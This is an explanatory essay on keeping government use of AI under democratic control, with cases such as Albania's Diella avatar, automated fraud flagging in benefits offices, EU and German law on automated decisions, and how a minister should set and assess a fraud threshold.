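# How a government can use AI and stay under democratic control

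## What separates a government that uses AI from one that is run by it

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) for much of the work of public offices, including sorting applications, searching records, drafting letters, estimating risks and answering questions from the public. Most of this is paperwork, but some of it affects whether a person gets money, medical treatment or a government contract. In those cases, the software comes close to exercising a power that democracies reserve for people who answer to voters.

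Such uses are already ordinary. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, lists several from the United States. Private insurers that run part of Medicare, the public health scheme for older people, use algorithms to review, approve and deny cover. A federal appeals judge has used AI for a second opinion on the plain meaning of words in a statute. One in five staff members in state legislatures reported using AI, and another two in five were considering it. None of this amounts to rule by machine, but when an algorithm turns down a treatment that a doctor ordered, it is fair to ask who made the decision.

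In an AI-using government, identifiable people set the AI's aims, can overrule it, answer for it and can lose their posts. In an AI-driven government, a system's outputs in effect settle public decisions, whoever signs them. Neither label has a settled definition, and writers describe the distinction in different terms. Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Andrew Sorota, head of research at Schmidt's office, use "algocracy", meaning government by algorithm, in *This Is No Way to Rule a Country*, a November 2025 essay for the New York Times. Schneier and Sanders write that people in democracies will not be fully governed *by* AI anytime soon, but that officials already govern them *with* it. They argue that AI enlarges the power of whoever holds it, so what matters is who that is. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) also refers to governing "with"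 digital systems, but pairs this with governing "over" them, meaning the state's hold on the platforms and infrastructure themselves. A state can do badly at either; for example, it may regulate technology companies firmly and still run opaque systems against its own citizens.

### Authority, delegation, discretion and accountability

A parking ticket is enough to introduce the ideas on which the distinction rests.

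Public authority is the state's power to bind people, grant or refuse them things, and enforce its decisions. A neighbour can ask a driver to move her car, but the city can fine her and collect the money even if she ignores the fine.

Delegation means handing that power down. The council that passed the parking rules will never see the car. It gave the power to fine to a department, which gave it to a warden. The warden answers to the department for the fines, and the department answers to the council.

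Discretion is the freedom the law leaves an official to choose between lawful outcomes. A parking warden, for example, may let off a driver who stopped for two minutes to help a passenger into a wheelchair. *AI Has a Democracy Problem*, a critical reply to Schneier and Sanders published on Schneier's site, argues that people who carry out a policy at street level make and change it as often as they execute it. Wardens who always forgive the two-minute stop create a rule that the council never voted on, and so would software that never forgave it.

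Accountability, as Mark Bovens defines it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), is a relationship between an actor and a forum. Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, wanted to narrow a word that he complained had become a "dustbin filled with good intentions". The actor is an official or an organisation, and the forum is whoever the actor must answer to, such as a superior, a court, an audit office or a parliament. The relationship has three stages, often shortened to information, debate and judgement: the actor must tell the forum what it did and why, the forum can ask questions and challenge the answers, and the forum can pass judgement, after which the actor may face consequences. In the parking case, the head of the department must tell a council committee why fines on one street have doubled. Members can question him, and if they find his explanation poor, they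 can overturn the policy or replace him.

Bovens's narrow definition of accountability excludes transparency and consultation, which often pass for it. Publishing the number of fines on a website is transparency. A forum needs that information, but publishing it doesn't oblige any forum to look at it. Asking residents where the yellow lines should go is consultation, which happens before the decision rather than after it, as accountability does. Bovens is less strict about consequences. He includes ombudsmen because many of them win redress for people even though they cannot punish anyone. Auditors can usually expose waste but not end it, so they rely on a parliament to press the minister, who presses the head of the agency.

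Software fits awkwardly into this scheme. A system can store records of what it did, and some can generate an explanation on request, which helps with the information stage. But a reprimand or a lost election means nothing to it, so a person or an organisation has to take the actor's place. Engin and colleagues base their idea of a "non-delegable core" on this point. Their claim is about the accountability that must accompany any exercise of governing authority, and they say explicitly that the claim holds however good the machine's output is.

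### Five questions to ask of a decision

Together these ideas give a test in five questions:

1. Who set the aim?
2. Who can change the outcome?
3. Who can stop the system?
4. Who must explain?
5. Who can lose office over it?

A satisfactory answer names a person or a body that holds the power in practice as well as on paper.

The question about aims comes first because a system can carry out a policy faithfully and still leave people unsure who chose it. Schneier and Sanders describe a Medicare programme that financially rewards contractors for using AI to reject requests for "wasteful" treatment. Critics called it a bounty on denying care. Schneier and Sanders point out that the same technology could instead shorten the wait for approval of treatments that patients need. Officials chose between those aims, and voters can hold them responsible for the choice. Schmidt and Sorota go further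 and argue that algorithms can optimise for efficiency but cannot decide between competing values.

Changing an outcome and stopping a system are separate powers. A caseworker who reopens a file helps one claimant, but the system goes on treating everyone else the same way. Usually only someone more senior can shut it down, and that person may never see a file. The question about explanation covers what Bovens calls information and debate. The question about office covers what he calls judgement. He accepts many kinds of consequence, but this question is deliberately limited to removal, because in a democracy the line of delegation should end with someone whom voters, or the parliament they elected, can remove.

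### Albania's virtual minister

Diella, an AI avatar, is the best-known case of a government appearing to hand power to a machine. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a member of his new cabinet on 11 September 2025. According to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025), it was to oversee all public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services, and make tenders "100 percent free from corruption". Schmidt and Sorota went further, writing that an avatar would make every decision about who wins state contracts, worth over $1 billion a year in total. They called this the first real step by any country toward algocracy, or rule by algorithm.

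Diella's documented work is more modest and amounts to running a help desk. It started in January 2025 as the assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. By September 2025 it had handled 972,000 interactions and put its digital stamp on 36,000 documents, according to the Council of Ministers' own page, reproduced in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. Five months after the announcement, Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, reported that Diella "remains a chatbot", and an IT expert she interviewed knew of no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. In September 2026 the head of the procurement agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was "still in development" and that staff had only just finished writing the technical specifications,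 as ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports. Diella may have played some part in a tender that nobody has reported, but on the public record it has not yet awarded a contract.

By the five questions, people are still largely in control here. Rama and his government set the aim. Speaking at the United Nations in September 2026, he called Diella an instrument that Albania had created to make services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs the system, could presumably switch it off. There are currently no Diella tenders, so it is hard to say whether anyone could change the result of one. Rama has, however, moved away from the idea of a sealed process. When he announced a second procurement system, Gjoni, in November 2026, he promised that anyone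 with concerns would be able to check the procedure by hand, "contrary to what was said at the beginning", according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. A losing bidder would want the right to have the award changed as well as the right to check the procedure.

The presidential decrees that appointed Rama and his cabinet also made him responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, Diella, which suggests that he must explain its decisions and can lose office over them. But ABC Color notes that no specific person was ever named as legally responsible for the decisions Diella might take. Responsibility for running a system is a looser obligation than answering for a particular award.

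Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament challenged the decrees in the Constitutional Court, which rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* reports that the majority found it could not review the request on the grounds the opposition had chosen. It did not rule that the appointment was constitutional. Klan Kosova's *Kushtetuesja nuk e njeh ministren “Diella”, por rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së* quotes the judges' view that Diella is not a constitutional office-holder, whatever terms the decrees use. They described it as a platform without legal personality. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports the court's broader principles. A technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace powers that the law gives to officials,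 and those officials remain responsible for whatever they do through it. Institutions must also be able to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data.

Two judges dissented. They wanted the court to decide the substance, because a minister has to be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility, and they refused to treat the title as only a matter of image, according to *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026). But no judge on either side thought that a chatbot could hold ministerial power. Calling Diella a minister gave it no authority, but a ruling that authority stays with officials cannot guarantee that they will read the tenders once the system is ready.

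The actor Anila Bisha says she signed a contract in December 2024 that let the government use her face and voice for the e-Albania assistant for one year, and that nobody told her they would be used for a minister. Shehu reports that she is suing the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, Rama and a private company for €1 million. The government denies misusing her likeness. Radio Nacional's *Ankesa për Diellan, Gjykata rrëzon kërkesën e aktores Anila Bisha* reports that a court refused in February 2026 to suspend the avatar while the case continues.

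The other dispute concerns AKSHI, where prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders and that, by August 2026, the investigation was still open, with charges but no indictments. The allegations may fail, but they still expose the weak point in the promise of an incorruptible minister, because the software depends on an agency whose staff can take bribes.

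### A person who signs everything

The reverse case gets no media attention. A hypothetical benefits office handles 1,000,000 claims a year, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its system flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones, which makes 9,000 correct flags and 49,500 false ones. Under office rules, only an official may refuse a claim, so an official opens each of the 58,500 flagged files, sees the flag and signs a refusal.

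This office has no avatar or software called a minister, and every letter carries a person's name. Yet 49,500 honest people lose their money in a year because of a score, and the answers to the five questions are worse here than in Tirana. A minister set the aim and might eventually lose office, and the director can probably stop the system. But in practice nobody changes an outcome, and an official explaining a refusal can say little more than that the system flagged it.

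Agreeing with the system every time doesn't by itself prove this failure, since a careful official would do the same if the system were always right. But here about 85 in every 100 flags are wrong, so an official who was really examining the files would constantly disagree with the system. If an official never disagrees, the decisions are effectively automated, because nobody exercised judgement that could have changed them. More generally, Engin and colleagues criticise rules that require a "human in the loop" for assuming that a person's formal presence is enough for accountability.

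Sorota's October 2025 essay *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* describes how an office comes to be run by AI. Officials with backlogs and tight budgets reach for whatever looks objective. The system's recommendation becomes the default, and later the rule. The clerk seldom overrides it, partly because the institution discourages deviation and partly because the clerk "has forgotten how". His example is the Netherlands, where automated systems tracked welfare benefits with minimal human intervention. More than 20,000 families faced false accusations of fraud, and the scandal contributed to the resignation of the whole government in 2021. The government did lose office, but too late to help the families, so asking who could lose office cannot replace asking the other four questions.

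### Degrees, and the habit of deferring

Most real arrangements lie somewhere between an office that treats AI as one adviser among several and an office that rubber-stamps its output. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) asks whether Bovens's information, debate and judgement actually operate in a given arrangement. He grades the answer as strong, adequate, strained or failing, where his earlier work used a plain yes or no. He rates COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates for American courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend, as strained. Trade secrecy blocks the information, and no forum exists where the developer or the court system must justify an error, although some places have restricted or withdrawn such tools. Rost separately grades whether outsiders can correct the system, and there he rates the same arrangement adequate, partly because Wisconsin's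 Supreme Court barred judges from letting the score determine a sentence. He rates American regulation of medical devices that contain AI as strong on accountability, since the regulator reviews evidence before sale and can order a recall. These are one analyst's grades, and Rost says that others might reasonably differ on the borderline ones. Separate grades are useful because one arrangement can do well on one heading and badly on another, which a single verdict would hide.

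The same goes for a whole government. The invented benefits office might use AI to transcribe phone calls, route letters and flag fraud. Transcription can leave every decision with staff while the fraud flags settle thousands of cases in the same office. A single label for the office, AI-using or AI-driven, therefore summarises many separate answers, and a label for the whole state summarises even more. A government can also drift one decision at a time from one condition toward the other, without passing a law or announcing anything.

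Sorota's larger fear is that citizens will not mind. He argues that representative democracy already rests on a "paradigm of deference", in which people vote every few years and politicians, regulators and experts decide things in between. AI makes deferring even more convenient. He thinks people who let machines settle mundane questions will struggle to take back control over serious ones.

His evidence for this habit is thin. He cites a Pew Research Center study in which people opened far fewer links when Google placed an AI summary above its search results, but how people search the web is weak evidence of whether they would contest the loss of a benefit. He also points to Soviet citizens who, after decades under an unresponsive bureaucracy, found it hard to take part in public debate when Mikhail Gorbachev invited them to. The comparison is suggestive, but those citizens learned helplessness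 from human officials rather than from AI.

One objection to Sorota's argument, which he partly grants, is that citizens already defer to people they cannot check. Hardly anyone can audit a central bank's decision on interest rates, and Sorota says neurosurgeons should make neurosurgical calls. If deference alone made a government undemocratic, representative government would be undemocratic with or without computers. He also accepts that AI may make some decisions more efficient and less biased. He objects that "a decision explained is still a decision imposed", but the same is true when a human tax inspector explains a decision in a letter.

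The reply works for citizens but less well for officials. A patient cannot check the surgeon, but other surgeons can, and a court can call them as witnesses. A voter cannot check the central banker, but a parliamentary committee can summon him and has economists to advise it. Ordinary deference to experts is tolerable because somebody else, in a forum of the kind Bovens describes, can judge their work independently. Relying on an AI system is no different in kind as long as somebody can still do this. That check is lost when the caseworker defers to the score, the manager to the caseworker's signature and the minister to the manager's report, because nobody in the line has looked at the claim.

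## Deciding which decisions may be handed to a machine

An office that wants a person to look at each claim has to decide this before it buys a system, because human review is harder to arrange once the staff who used to read the files have moved to other work. The office should therefore start by listing the decisions it makes and sorting them into those a machine may make alone, those where it may help an official, and those where it should not be used.

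A government should sort individual decisions by whether a machine may make them, because one benefit claim involves many decisions, such as whether the form is complete, whether the claimant's savings are too high, and whether her story is true. Governments more often sort whole tools. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that American federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them, about one in eight, as "high-impact". That label identifies the uses that matter most, but an agency still has to work out which steps in them need an official.

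### What to ask about each decision

A public office needs a legal basis for what it does, so the first question is whether any law lets it make a given decision by machine. Most benefit laws were written when only officials could decide, and a general power to grant or refuse claims doesn't obviously include a power to let software do it.

The government should next establish how much discretion the law leaves. A rule that pays €80 a month for each child under six leaves none once the office knows the child's age, while a rule that lets the office waive a debt "where repayment would be unreasonable" leaves a lot. Software that applies the second rule needs a definition of "unreasonable", which probably comes from past decisions or a designer's guess, so it replaces the official's judgement with a standard that nobody enacted.

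The office should then ask how serious an error would be and whether it could undo it. Even an error that the office can reverse may do lasting harm. It can repay a wrongly stopped housing benefit in full after six months, but the claimant may have lost the flat by then. The harm also depends on the direction of the error, since a wrong approval costs the treasury some money, while a wrong refusal can leave a claimant unable to pay her rent. The office can therefore split a decision in two, so that the machine approves clear cases and sends every likely refusal to a person.

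Finally, a rule may contain a choice between competing interests that the legislature has not made. Unlike discretion, which is exercised one claimant at a time, such a choice can be built into a setting that applies to everyone and that no claimant sees. Austria's public employment service, the AMS, built an algorithm that grouped job seekers by their prospects. Digital Watch's *Discriminatory employment algorithm towards women and disabled* reports that it was likely to place a woman in a lower group than a man with the same experience and qualifications. The head of the service did not deny that it discriminated, but answered that the AMS had committed half its resources to women and that few women were in the lowest group. People whom voters can remove should decide whether a jobs service should let past disadvantage lower a woman's score and then compensate her elsewhere, because that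 is a political question.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them similarly seriously. It allows exceptions where a contract requires such a decision, where the person explicitly consents, and where EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards. A benefits office will usually need the last of these, and the regulation's preamble lists monitoring fraud and tax evasion among the purposes a law may authorise. Article 22 therefore allows a benefits office to automate these decisions fully, provided that a legislature has agreed to it.

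A decision may still count as "solely" automated under Article 22 even if an official signs it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered the case of a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent the lender negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and added that its customers made the actual decisions. The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Otherwise, the CJEU reasoned, SCHUFA would owe the woman no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how the score worked. The CJEU also read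 Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains.

In the invented benefits office, officials refuse all 58,500 claims that the system flags, so the flag looks very much like a decision in this sense. The match isn't exact, because the judges were worried about a gap between two organisations, and the benefits office runs its own system and can't claim not to know how it produces the flags. But the judges also worried that organisations would get round Article 22 by calling a score mere preparation, and that applies just as well to an office that produces scores for its own staff.

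The ruling makes the law less certain. *Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026) reports the criticism that the test is now how much a human mattered to a decision, which is harder to prove than whether one took part. In the case of the AMS algorithm, the dispute lasted five years. Austria's data protection authority ruled against the tool in August 2020. *Austria*, a notice from the international employers' organisation IOE, reported that the Supreme Administrative Court had classed it as automated decision-making. That court sent the case back, and on 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court cleared the tool because the advisers had kept full authority to decide, according to a summary by Eurofound, an EU agency. PPC Land reports that the advisers also had to record disagreements with job seekers about their scores, which helped to distinguish them from banks that simply followed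 SCHUFA. The decision was of little use to the AMS, which had deleted its data in 2020 and whose project has been scrapped, as The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* reports.

In the same month, the Austrian authority barred the credit agency KSV1870 from scoring a complainant for use in automated decisions without their consent, according to datenschutz notizen, a data protection blog. The two outcomes differed because of what people did with the score once they had it. An office can't know in advance which outcome to expect unless it has decided what role its officials will play.

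Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed moving it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, and the digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states' first compromise draft dropped the idea. In April 2026, the Council of the EU was still negotiating a second draft of the wider package.

### Germany's rule on discretion, and Britain's looser one

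Germany adds a test that Article 22 lacks. Under section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue a decision entirely by machine only if a legal provision permits this and the law leaves neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation" (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). The margin of appreciation is an authority's freedom to judge whether the facts meet a vague legal term, such as whether an exam answer is good enough. Courts review such judgments only lightly. The section has applied since 2017. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer explain that lawmakers wanted the legislature, not the administration, to pick the procedures suitable for automation. The legislature has picked few so far, and their examples are the broadcasting fee notice and motor vehicle registration.

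Discretion is an imperfect guide to what a machine can do. A phrase like "prevailing public interest" formally leaves an office no discretion, because a court can fully review the office's reading of it, but that doesn't make the phrase easier to program. Conversely, an official may have discretion on paper while the facts leave only one lawful outcome, and Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer think an automated decision may then be lawful. If a machine exercises discretion that the law reserves for a person, its decision is unlawful and may even be void.

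German benefits offices follow section 31a of the social code's tenth book instead of section 35a. It allows full automation whenever nothing about the case calls for an official. Guckelberger (2024), in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*, notes that this leaves the choice to automate to the administration. The office must still consider relevant facts that a claimant reports and that the automated procedure would miss. The stricter rule, section 35a, covers the broadcasting fee, while the looser one covers payments that people live on, although errors in those payments are likely to be more serious. This is partly because the finance and social affairs ministries insisted on keeping their own codes when Germany wrote its general procedure act in the 1970s.

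Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it with a looser rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. An organisation may now generally take significant decisions by machine alone if it informs the person and lets her make representations, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A British benefits office could therefore automate refusals based on income more freely than refusals based on a medical assessment. Because the protection now comes after the decision, it depends on people asking for it. If an office refused all 49,500 honest claimants whom its system flags, a human would look only at the files of those who complained.

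### When the machine is better than the official

Much of this law treats a human decision as the safe option, which is hard to defend when the human makes more mistakes. Suppose officials in the invented office, working without the system, would catch 70% of fraudulent claims and wrongly stop 8% of honest ones. They would catch 7,000 frauds where the system catches 9,000, and stop 79,200 honest people where it stops 49,500. Requiring officials to decide would then wrongly stop 29,700 more honest people a year and miss 2,000 more frauds.

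In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher of law John Danaher argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in the procedure and understand it, and that opaque algorithms leave less room for both, even when the results are good. He models this on David Estlund's argument against rule by experts, that knowing best doesn't give anyone the right to rule people who could reasonably reject their authority. Danaher doubts that either resisting such systems or adapting to them would work without giving up other things people value in public decisions.

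Nobody can refute an argument of this form with better numbers, and in the invented office the 29,700 people are worse off if it is accepted. But the argument seems weaker for some decisions than for others. Whether a claimant hid a second income is a question of fact, and the legislature has already decided what follows from the answer. A better instrument for establishing that fact doesn't obviously rule anybody, any more than a breathalyser does. Danaher's objection is stronger when the claimant cannot find out which fact the instrument is supposed to have established. This is the case with a fraud flag, which records that her claim resembles past frauds without identifying anything she lied about.

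Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, also argues that accuracy is not enough, but uses legitimacy in a sociological sense, to mean whether the people under a power widely believe that others exercise it rightfully. Abiri's evidence is social media, where platforms gave far more people a voice and still faced a public revolt over who had authorised them to set the rules. Abiri's standard could fail in a way that Danaher's could not, by counting an accurate system that nobody understood as legitimate because claimants had come to trust it.

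Legislatures give agencies great power because agencies are expert and can respond quickly when circumstances change. In *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), the American law professors Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron argue that automation removes both qualities, and with them the justification for giving agencies that power. Abiri summarises the harms they list: opaque refusals, outputs without reasons people can understand, records too thin for a court to review, and policy that changes with each new version of a model, without public comment.

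An accurate machine weakens Calo and Citron's point about expertise, since the software in the example detects fraud better than the staff do, but their point about responding to change still holds. If the rent rules change in March, a model trained on last year's claims may start to make mistakes, and an office that has let its own knowledge lapse might not notice for months. Calo and Citron want agencies to adopt technology only where it strengthens the qualities that justify their power. An office that had its best investigators test the model against fresh cases could probably meet that standard.

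*Regulating by Robot* (2017), by Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, is more permissive. It argues that machine learning, properly understood, can fit within the existing limits of American law. When Congress delegates power to an agency, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. A learning algorithm cannot run until a person has stated its objective in mathematical terms, so it follows a more exact principle than most statutes contain. Courts also dislike delegation to private parties, who may serve their own interests. Software has no interests of its own, although its supplier does. To decide whether a procedure is fair, American courts weigh the claimant's interest, the risk of error and the burden on the government, so a machine that makes fewer errors strengthens the government's case.

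The accurate machine is therefore Coglianese and Lehr's best example, but it also shows how much their argument depends on whoever states the objective. "Make as few errors as possible" is not an objective until somebody decides how many missed frauds are as bad as refusing one honest claimant. If a contractor's data scientist picks that number, a human has set the aim, but the legislature has not. The law has also changed since 2017. Caputo points out that the Supreme Court declined to revive the stricter doctrine against delegation in 2025, which supports Coglianese and Lehr's argument. But the Court now also requires Congress to clearly authorise major policy choices, which makes it riskier for an agency to build such a choice into a model.

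Aziz Huq, who teaches law at the University of Chicago, goes furthest in favour of machine decisions. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he examines the grounds for such a right, including accuracy, participation, reasons and attention to the individual, and finds that none of them supports it in general. He would usually give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. A fraud score is well calibrated if, for example, about 15% of the claims scored at 15% turn out to be fraudulent. For the 29,700 people whom only the officials would have stopped, Huq's right is plainly worth more than a right to a human decision.

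Calibration is still a weaker guarantee than it sounds. Only about 15% of the office's flags are correct. If its scores were perfectly calibrated, the flagged claims would average a score of about 15%, and an office that refused them all would be refusing people whom its own system rated, on average, 85% likely to be honest. The fault would lie in how the office used the scores, not in the scores themselves, so neither a calibrated machine nor an official's signature would fix it.

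### Sorting five tasks

A machine's accuracy should count for a great deal when a question has a right answer, but it doesn't apply when the law leaves a choice open, because there is no right answer until someone makes that choice. Five tasks in the invented office range from questions with a right answer to choices the law leaves open.

| Task | Freedom the law leaves | Effect of an error | Who should decide |
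|---|---|---|---|
| Routing mail | Almost none | Usually a few days' delay | Machine |
| Calculating a fixed entitlement | None, once the facts are known | Serious but mostly repayable | Machine, if a law permits it |
| Flagging fraud | Some, over whom to investigate | Mild if a flag leads to a check, grave if it leads to a refusal | Machine flags, official decides |
| Judging hardship | Wide | Grave and sometimes permanent | Official |
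| Setting the fraud threshold | Wide, if the law is silent | Reaches every claimant at once | Minister, answerable to parliament |

Even routing mail needs some care. If the software sends an appeal to the wrong team and the deadline passes, someone can lose a legal right over a trivial error. The office can easily prevent this by treating the appeal as filed on the day the letter arrived.

For fixed entitlements, German tax offices offer a workable model. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer describe how software assesses returns without an official unless a risk system flags the return, staff select it for a random check, or the taxpayer asks for an official in a special section of the form. A benefits office could use the same three triggers for human review. It would also need a lawyer to check the rules as programmers have written them, because a phrase like "monthly income" can mean income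 in a calendar month or four weeks' wages, and the software will apply whichever reading is coded to every claim.

Officials should use a fraud flag to open an investigation, never to decide its outcome. Checking every flag is costly. If each of the 58,500 flagged files takes an hour, the office needs about 35 full-time officials for this alone, and a manager under pressure will be tempted to treat the flag as proof of fraud.

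Hardship is the clearest case for leaving a decision to a person. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) gives three fairness-related reasons for human oversight: it may correct errors, it leaves somebody to hold responsible, and it brings in empathy and context. A more accurate machine weakens only the first. The paper's example of empathy is a teacher who asks why a pupil keeps failing and learns that the pupil looks after siblings at home. Hardship clauses exist for facts like this, which the form has no box for. Officials do judge hardship unevenly, but an office can reduce this with internal guidelines, such as always waiving a debt when rent takes more than half of a claimant's income. A machine could apply that guideline, although a person would still have to read the claims that fall outside it.

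### The threshold

Setting the fraud threshold looks like the most technical of the five tasks. The system scores each claim, and somebody has to choose the score above which it flags a claim. Suppose a higher threshold would catch 70% of frauds and flag only 1% of honest claims. The office would then catch 7,000 frauds instead of 9,000 and flag 9,900 honest people instead of 49,500.

The software is the same in both cases, and no further testing will show which setting is correct. The higher setting misses 2,000 more frauds but flags 39,600 fewer honest people, or about 20 fewer for each extra missed fraud. An office that stays at the lower setting is treating one missed fraud as at least as bad as flagging about 20 honest people.

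The same reasoning works for any threshold. Let *F* be the harm of missing a fraud, *H* the harm of flagging an honest claim, and *p* the probability that a claim is fraudulent. Flagging does more good than harm when *p* × *F* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*. At the threshold *t* the two sides are equal, which gives

*F* / *H* = (1 − *t*) / *t*.

Whoever sets the threshold for flagging a case as fraud is choosing how to weigh missed frauds against false flags, even if they don't realize it. With calibrated scores, a threshold of 50% treats the two harms as equal. A threshold of 10% treats a missed fraud as nine times as bad as a false flag, and a threshold of 90% does the reverse.

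The right ratio depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag leads to a phone call, *H* is small, and making 20 unnecessary calls may be justified to stop one fraud. If it leads to a refusal, the same threshold denies money to 20 honest families to catch one cheat, and few ministers would defend that in parliament. The office therefore has to set the threshold and the consequence together, and review the threshold whenever it changes the consequence.

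None of the legal tests above reliably covers the choice of a threshold. Article 22 and section 35a apply to decisions about particular people, and a threshold is a general rule. The American doctrine on major questions applies only to large policies, and one number in a benefits office's software would probably not qualify. The reason to leave the choice to the minister therefore has to be the criterion about value choices. Analysts can calculate what each setting would cost and whom it would hurt, and the minister should then choose one and publish the reasons.

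A benefits office could reasonably keep the signs of fraud it looks for confidential, as German tax offices do with the criteria of their risk system, because publishing them could help fraudsters. The office doesn't have the same reason to withhold its error rates, because knowing that it flags 5% of honest claims doesn't help anyone to cheat.

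## Assessing a system before it is approved

To choose a fraud threshold sensibly, a minister needs measurements of how each option would affect claimants. One purpose of an impact assessment is to provide these measurements. The assessment is carried out before a system is used, and it documents whom the system may affect and how severely.

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets out what such a study must cover in an American federal agency. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, and agencies know the memorandum as M-25-21. Its list also suits the invented benefits office before it switches on its fraud flag.

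### Purpose, people and data

The office should state the system's purpose specifically enough to test whether the system achieves it. It can test "finding more fraudulent claims than our staff find now, while stopping fewer honest ones" by measuring how its staff perform and comparing the system with them, but "tackling fraud" is too vague to test. M-25-21 calls for this kind of comparison with the agency's existing process.

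The office then lists the people the system could affect. A stopped payment hurts the claimant and any partner or children who live on it. Some people will cope worse than others. A claimant with savings can wait a month for a correction, but one who can't read the letter may never ask for a correction. For each kind of harm, the office should record how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it.

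The next step is to check whether the data suit the purpose. A fraud model learns from claims that investigators confirmed as fraudulent, and investigators find fraud only where they look. If they spent ten years concentrating on single parents, single parents will be overrepresented in the records, and the model will send investigators back to them. M-25-21 requires a summary of the data and their fitness for the purpose, including any information about groups that discrimination law protects. A summary can expose the problem, but to learn how common fraud is in each group, the office would have to investigate a random sample of claims.

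### Testing the fraud flag

Only 1% of claims are fraudulent. The system catches 90% of those and flags 5% of honest claims. Its supplier could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate, since it sorts 949,500 of a million claims correctly, but a system that never flagged any claim would be 99% accurate.

The share of flags that are correct is a more useful measure. Only 9,000 of the 58,500 flags, or 15.4%, are correct, mostly because fraud is so rare. Even a small error rate produces many false flags across 990,000 honest people.

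Suppose a better model still caught 90% of frauds but flagged only 1% of honest claims. It would flag 9,000 fraudulent claims and 9,900 honest ones, so 47.6% of its flags would be right. At an hour per file, checking them would take about 11 full-time officials instead of 35. That is a big improvement, but the office still couldn't refuse claims based on a flag alone, because slightly more than half of the flags would be wrong. For 90% of flags to be right, the model would have to flag only about 0.1% of honest claims.

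The mix of claims in a test matters just as much. If a supplier tests the original system on 1,000 claims, half of them fraudulent, the system will flag 450 fraudulent claims and 25 honest ones, so 95% of its flags will be right. In the office, where fraud is much rarer, only 15% of its flags are right. An assessment therefore has to use claims with the same rate of fraud as in practice, or correct for the difference.

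Agencies can test a model even when its supplier keeps it secret. Memorandum M-25-21 tells them to query the service and observe the outputs, or to give the vendor test data and obtain the results. The first method seems safer because a vendor that has the test data could train its model on them, a risk the memorandum mentions elsewhere.

The office also has to break the results down by group, because an average can hide large differences between groups. If a tenth of honest claimants have irregular earnings, and the system flags 23% of them but only 3% of the rest, the overall rate is still 5%. But that tenth receives 22,770 of the 49,500 false flags, or 46%, probably because their income changes from month to month in ways that resemble concealment.

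### Alternatives, a signature and a way out

One option is not to use the system, and M-25-21 requires agencies to consider the effects of "using or not using AI". If the office checked 58,500 claims at random, it would find about 585 frauds. The system finds 9,000 for the same effort, about 15 times as many. This is a strong argument for using the flag to choose whom to investigate, even though most flags are wrong. The office should also estimate the cost of simpler alternatives, such as a clearer form or a monthly check against payroll records, which might prevent many of the mistakes that look like fraud.

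A named official then has to approve the system. Under M-25-21, a reviewer from inside the agency who took no part in the development first comments on the assessment. The comments go to the official who accepts the risk and signs, so that official can't later claim ignorance of a written warning. The memorandum weakens this safeguard by telling agencies to let officials accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level". That makes sense for software that routes letters, but for a system that will flag 49,500 honest people a year, the director should sign, and the minister should already have chosen the threshold.

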